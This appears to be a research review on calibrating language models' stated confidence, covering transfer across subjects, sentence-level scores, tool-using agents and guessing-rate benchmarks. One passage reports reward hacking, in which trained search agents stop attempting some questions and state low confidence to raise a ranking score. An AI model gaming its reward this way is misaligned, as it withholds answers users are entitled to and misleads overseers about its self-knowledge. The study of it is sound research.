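Stated confidence gets less attention, and Anthropic's September card lists no test of it in its contents. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert questions that several developers use, does include a calibration measure. In mid-2025, most models had a calibration error above 70% on it. But the exam was designed to contain questions that the best models would fail, so the choice of questions may explain part of that error.

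Anthropic already runs adversarial questioning on a large scale for other purposes. Its automated audit gives each of two investigator models about 2,100 starting instructions for drawing out deception, flattery, false claims of having finished a task and other bad behaviour. The same investigators could look for confident factual errors if they had documents to check the answers against. A second team would then have to write new questions of the kinds that produced errors, without seeing how the model had answered the first ones.

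## Does trained self-knowledge carry over to new subjects, long answers and agents?

A developer who trains a model's confidence on trivia already has the answers, so the training is useful only if the model's confidence stays accurate on questions without known answers. Most methods so far use short questions with known answers, but people ask chatbots for essays, advice and long pieces of work.

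Earlier experiments give mixed evidence on transfer. After RLCR training, confidence moved in the right direction on unfamiliar question sets, but by far too little. Collaborative self-play gave Gemma no clear advantage in judging whether it could answer unseen questions from memory.

### From maths to factual questions

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied transfer between more distant subjects in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen3 4B only on maths problems, then tested it on the obscure facts in SimpleQA. They wanted one model to serve both cautious users and users willing to risk more errors. Given a threshold t, it should answer when its chance of being right is at least t, and otherwise abstain.

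Their most direct method put a random threshold t in each training prompt and deducted t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. It failed because the model abstained about as often whatever the threshold was, and it declined too many questions even when wrong answers carried no penalty.

They had more success when the model stated a confidence and a simple rule then compared it with the threshold. For training, they averaged the reward over all thresholds, scaling down the points at strict ones to keep the penalties bounded. This average equals the RLCR reward, as explained earlier, so the results also show how far RLCR's training can carry over.

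The researchers also tried reading confidence from PPO's critic, a second network that learns during training to predict the reward. The table compares both methods on 100 very hard maths problems and on SimpleQA, using a smoothed version of ECE.

| Model | Accuracy, maths | AUROC, maths | ECE, maths | Accuracy, SimpleQA | AUROC, SimpleQA | ECE, SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, before this training | 29.1% | 0.72 | 0.63 | 6.2% | 0.56 | 0.82 |
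| Qwen3 4B, stated confidence | 39.5% | 0.90 | 0.18 | 5.8% | 0.70 | 0.46 |
| Qwen3 4B, critic | 38.7% | 0.88 | 0.06 | 3.1% | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.4% | 0.70 | 0.43 | 54.5% | 0.56 | 0.45 |
| GPT-5 | 68.0% | 0.71 | 0.16 | 43.8% | 0.84 | 0.10 |

Wu and colleagues say that their small model's calibration error on SimpleQA was on par with that of much larger models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. It did match Gemini's, though the small model was only about a tenth as accurate. But Grok 4's error was lower, at 0.31, and GPT-5's was far lower still.

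Gemini was also easy to match, because its calibration error is almost the same as its error rate, as it would be if the model were certain of every answer. Qwen answered very few questions correctly, so a constant confidence of 6% would have given it almost no calibration error. If its calibration error was all overconfidence, its average confidence was about 52% after training, down from about 88% before.

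The AUROC is better evidence of transfer. It rose from 0.56 to 0.70 on a subject not covered in training, while accuracy stayed about the same. Wu and colleagues conclude that a model can learn calibration independently of factual knowledge.

After training on maths, Qwen was better at ranking its factual answers by how likely they were to be right, but it had not learned how often they were right overall. Similarly, the critic ranked the factual answers slightly better than stated confidence did, but its calibration error was much larger. A developer could correct the overall level of confidence with some graded questions from the new subject, as Kumaran and colleagues did for GPT-4o.

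Even the gain in ranking may overstate Qwen's self-knowledge. Wu and colleagues point out that very weak models can assess themselves more easily than models that are right about half the time. Qwen was right only 6% of the time, so it may have reached 0.70 largely by recognising a few famous subjects.

### Scoring a long answer in parts

Suppose a biography makes 20 claims, each with an independent 95% chance of being right. The chance that all 20 are right is 36%. A score of 36% for the whole biography would be accurate, but it could lead a reader to discard an answer that is mostly true. A score of 95% would accurately describe the average claim, but neither score would help the reader find the claim that needs checking.

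Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LoVeC*, trained Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B to write a confidence score from 0 to 10 after every sentence. A language model with access to evidence graded each sentence's accuracy, and a logarithmic reward depended on how well the confidence score matched that grade. A false sentence didn't lose reward if its confidence score was low. This could encourage bland sentences that are easy to score, so the researchers also rewarded informative answers. They found that the answers became no shorter or less accurate.

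The training questions covered subjects from real chatbot conversations. The table shows Llama's results on two sets it hadn't trained on. The correlation measures how well the scores rank sentences by accuracy, and this version of the ECE allows for sentences that are partly right.

| Source of confidence | ECE, biographies | Correlation, biographies | ECE, PopQA | Correlation, PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
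| Stated, no training | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| Comparing repeated answers | 0.30 | 0.64 | 0.23 | 0.63 |
| Stated, after SFT | 0.26 | 0.59 | 0.28 | 0.53 |
| Stated, after GRPO | 0.11 | 0.69 | 0.05 | 0.63 |
| Stated, after DPO | 0.06 | 0.67 | 0.04 | 0.63 |

Reinforcement learning made the stated scores far better calibrated than any alternative in the table. The scores ranked sentences only about as well as comparing repeated answers did, but that comparison took 20 times as long. Combining it with the DPO model's scores raised the correlation by about another 0.05, so the two methods capture partly different information. The trained models also did well on short trivia questions, with results close to those of a model trained on such questions using Stangel and colleagues' method.

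A score for a whole sentence can still be ambiguous. If the sentence is "She was born in Leeds in 1931", a 5 could mean that the model is sure of the town and wrong about the year, or that it is unsure of both. Scoring individual claims avoids this, but grading every claim for training is expensive.

Wu and colleagues found a way to train a model's confidence in each step of a maths solution without grading the steps. The model states a confidence for each step, and a formula combines these into one overall confidence, which is compared with the final result during training. They tried both multiplying the confidences and taking the lowest one.

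If a wrong solution has ten steps, each with a stated confidence of 80%, the product is 11%. That is suitably low for a wrong solution, so training on the product does little to correct the model's overconfidence in the steps. If the combined score is the minimum instead, it can be 11% only if at least one step gets that score, which encourages the model to find the weakest step. When GPT-5 judged the steps, AUROC rose from 0.62 before training to 0.74 with the product and 0.79 with the minimum.

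This works in maths because a wrong step usually makes the final answer wrong. A biography has no final answer, and a wrong birth date may leave every other sentence true, so it is harder to avoid grading the parts.

### Searching and running code

Access to tools changes a model's confidence as well as its accuracy. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) compared three versions of Qwen2.5 3B: one without tools, one instructed to use a tool, and one trained with the tool through reinforcement learning. The table shows their average confidence on questions that all three got wrong.

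| Questions and tool | No tool | Instructed to use it | Trained to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, search | 88% | 90% | 95% |
| HotpotQA, search | 86% | 91% | 97% |
| AIME 2024 maths, code | 97% | 92% | 87% |
| AIME 2025 maths, code | 97% | 90% | 88% |
| MATH-500, code | 97% | 91% | 89% |

Search made the model more confident in its wrong answers, and running code made it less confident in them. Xuan and colleagues attribute this to the fact that a search nearly always returns some text, which often shares words with the question even if it doesn't contain the answer, while faulty code often produces an error message.

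The explanation is plausible, but the experiment changed both the subject and the tool. Confidence in maths also started at 97%, so it had little room to rise. A model that states 87% confidence in wrong answers is still badly overconfident, whichever way its confidence moved.

Xuan and colleagues then trained search agents to state their confidence. The results below are for SimpleQA Verified, a cleaned-up subset of SimpleQA that was not in the training data.

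| Reward | Accuracy, 3B | ECE, 3B | AUROC, 3B | Accuracy, 7B | ECE, 7B | AUROC, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 34.8% | 0.61 | 0.70 | 40.7% | 0.44 | 0.78 |
| RLCR | 21.2% | 0.03 | 0.98 | 24.4% | 0.05 | 0.94 |
| RLCR with a third of the Brier penalty | 35.8% | 0.20 | 0.74 | 40.5% | 0.18 | 0.80 |
| Xuan and colleagues' reward | 36.6% | 0.19 | 0.76 | 40.9% | 0.15 | 0.84 |

RLCR reached an AUROC of 0.98 on a kind of question for which Yona and colleagues knew of no method that had reached 0.95, but the models lost about 40% of their right answers. Xuan and colleagues interpret this as reward hacking, in which a model stops trying to answer some questions and states very low confidence on them. Those failures are easy to rank below real attempts, so they raise AUROC without improving self-knowledge.

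RLCR rewards an honest attempt more, but at a 10% chance of being right the difference is only 0.01 points, which may be too small to affect training.

Xuan and colleagues' reward creates a larger gap between right and wrong answers. With stated confidence q, a right answer earns 1 + β₁(1 − (1 − q)²) and a wrong one earns −β₂q², so even the least confident right answer earns at least one point more than any wrong one. Under Tan and colleagues' condition on slopes, reporting honest confidence maximizes the expected reward only if β₁ and β₂ are equal. In the experiment, this reward preserved accuracy and cut ECE by about two thirds.

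The agents had trained with a fixed copy of Wikipedia, and the researchers report that the improvement in calibration carried over to live web search. The same reward helped a model that solves maths problems with code, but on the hardest competition problems its ECE stayed above 0.5.

### Predicting success on a long task

An agent on a long task has to decide repeatedly whether to continue or ask for help. It should base each decision on the probability that the whole task will succeed, and its confidence in the latest step is a poor estimate of that probability.

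In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models to predict their success on programming tasks before attempting them. Every model was overconfident, but most were better than chance at predicting which tasks they would solve.

The researchers then offered each model a series of nine contracts. Completing a task earned $1, failing cost $1, and the model could decline. They chose the tasks so that each model could solve half, which meant accepting every contract would earn nothing on average. After some failures, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined about half the contracts and made a profit. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as many as before and roughly broke even. Sonnet's profit came mostly from greater caution, since it hadn't become better at picking the tasks it could solve.

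In the contract experiment, the models' choices were roughly rational given the probabilities they stated, so the main problem was their overconfidence. On exam questions, by contrast, Wang and colleagues found that models ignored the penalty for mistakes.

For longer tasks, Barkan and colleagues used 500 repairs to real software and asked for a new prediction after every action. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, although the researchers had expected predictions to improve as the models learned more about each task. Only four of the ten models were significantly better at telling successes from failures after finishing than after the first action. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* reports an even larger gap on finished programming work, where Gemini predicted a 77% success rate and achieved 22%.

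Results on research tasks are more encouraging. In *Last Step Matters* (2026), agents' stated confidence at the final step had an average AUROC of 0.85 across 15 combinations of model and test, but their confidence early in the task predicted failure poorly. One likely reason is that agents often change their line of search, so early doubts may concern one they later abandon. Final confidence can help a user decide whether to trust a finished report, but it comes too late to save the time and money spent producing it.

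Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, tried to train an agent to warn of failure earlier. Qwen2.5 7B made six attempts at each task in a simulated household, where it had to find and move objects by typing commands. At every step it stated the probability that the attempt would succeed, and its reward was based on the Brier score of these predictions against the outcome.

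ECE fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, depending on the version of the reward. Most of that drop came from the agent learning how rarely it succeeds. Only 5.7% of the steps belonged to successful attempts, so a constant confidence of 5.7% would have given a Brier score of 0.054. The trained agents scored between 0.044 and 0.054, little or no better than the constant.

Training raised the agents' AUROC, measured over the first three steps, from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. But when Hathidara compared successful and failed attempts at the same task, AUROC went from 0.61 to between 0.59 and 0.66, with no clear improvement. The agents had become better at recognising tasks they usually fail, but not at noticing when a particular attempt was going wrong. In a set of text adventure games, training did help them tell successful attempts from failed ones during the first three steps, but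 the gain disappeared when Hathidara counted every step.

A model can be calibrated without being able to tell its right attempts from its wrong ones. Wu and colleagues describe a model that answers a question twice, once rightly and once wrongly, and states 50% confidence both times. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't help anyone choose between the answers. Similarly, Hathidara's agent could help a developer decide which jobs to give to a person from the start, but would be less useful for deciding when a person should step in.

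### How often leading models guess

Artificial Analysis, an independent firm that tests AI models, publishes a figure that readers could easily mistake for a measure of calibration. It comes from AA-Omniscience, the factual test that Anthropic also uses. *Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro boast best-in-class multimodal reasoning* gives the definition of this "hallucination rate":

hallucination rate = wrong answers / all responses that aren't correct, including refusals

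Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. The firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

These rates measure how willing a model is to abstain when it doesn't have the right answer. They don't reflect the confidence a model states, or the right answers it loses by abstaining. Suppose two models could each answer 50 of 100 questions correctly. Model M abstains on 80 questions chosen at random, and gets 10 of the other 20 right and 10 wrong. Its rate is 10/90, or 11%, although it can't tell which questions it can answer. Model N answers all 50 it knows, guesses wrongly on 25 and abstains on 25. Its rate is 50%, but it is much more useful and has better self-knowledge.

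MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model with about a billion parameters, is a real example. It had the lowest rate, 1%, on Artificial Analysis' list from about September 2026. The most accurate model on that list, Claude Fable 5.1, got 67% of the questions right. GPT-6.2 Astra also combines wide knowledge with frequent guessing, and only Claude Fable 5.2 was more accurate in November.

The rate can also change quickly. Artificial Analysis' September 2026 article on GPT-6.1 Sol reports a rate of 54%, down from 60% for GPT-6 Sol, which was released a week earlier, while accuracy rose 8 points. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 88% in late 2025, far above the Gemini 4 models' rates less than a year later, though Artificial Analysis has revised the test since.

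None of this shows how the companies trained their models. A developer could lower the rate with a penalty for wrong answers, examples of refusals, or an instruction to abstain when unsure. A model trained to state accurate probabilities might still have a high rate, because it could give its best guess with 20% confidence, and the test would count a wrong guess as a mistake whatever its stated confidence. To compare the models' self-knowledge, we would need the companies to publish the stated confidence for each answer and whether the answer was correct.

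### What too much hedging costs

A low guessing rate helps users only if the model still answers what it knows. Wu and colleagues therefore require that, of the questions a model declines at threshold t, it would have answered less than a fraction t correctly. Several leading models broke this rule on the hard maths problems, even at fairly low thresholds, so they declined too often.

A less visible drawback of hedged answers is that the user has to check them. Suppose a model gives 100 answers and 10 are wrong. If it hedges on 20 answers, including 8 of the wrong ones, the user can find 8 errors with 20 checks. If it hedges on 80, including the same 8, finding them takes 80 checks. The error rate is then 10% with or without a hedge, so a sensible user would start to ignore the hedges.

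The right amount of hedging depends on the stakes. If a check costs k, always finds the error, and prevents a loss of L, it is worth making when the answer's chance of being right is below

1 − k/L

If a mistake on a pub quiz question is only twice as bad as having to check the answer, checking is worthwhile when the answer has less than a 50% chance of being right. If a mistake about a drug dose is 100 times as bad as having to check, checking is worthwhile below 99%. An answer with a 90% chance of being right therefore needs a warning for the drug dose but not for the quiz. A model with one fixed level of caution will hedge too much for some users and too little for others.

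A calibrated confidence score lets users apply their own threshold, though a score after every sentence would make an essay tiresome to read. An application could hide the scores and highlight only the sentences that fall below a threshold the user chooses. The training experiments on sentences, tools and agents measured accuracy and calibration, but not how much time people spent on needless checks or how soon they began ignoring warnings. Developers who choose a reward that favours underconfidence should measure those effects too.

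### Questions with no checkable answer

Suppose someone asks a model whether to leave a secure job and open a bakery. A good reply includes facts, such as what commercial ovens cost, and training like LoVeC's can teach the model to attach a confidence to those sentences. It also includes forecasts, such as a 70% chance that the bakery will survive two years. Developers might wait up to two years to check that forecast, and a single outcome would reveal little about whether 70% was the right confidence, but they could grade many such forecasts together.

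The remaining part is a judgement about whether the risk is worth taking for this person. Calibration has no clear meaning there, because there is no record of right and wrong answers to compare with the model's confidence. Faithfulness still has a clear meaning. If the model recommends leaving the job in 12 of 20 sampled replies, it shouldn't sound certain in the one the user sees. But a model that gives the same bad advice in all 20 replies could sound certain and still pass this test.

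Developers can ask people to rate the advice, which brings back the problem of raters rewarding whatever sounds convincing, or they can train the model on checkable questions and hope its caution carries over to advice. Xuan and colleagues say their method doesn't address cases such as long reports and planning. Zhang and colleagues limited their work to factual accuracy because there were established ways to check it.

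Developers can't directly measure whether self-knowledge transfers to questions they can't grade. They can approximate that test by leaving a checkable subject out of training and using its answer key only for the final test. Wu and colleagues did this when they trained a model on maths and tested it on SimpleQA, where it was right 6% of the time with an average confidence of around 50%. A closer test for advice would use old medical or business decisions whose results are now known, with the results kept out of training.
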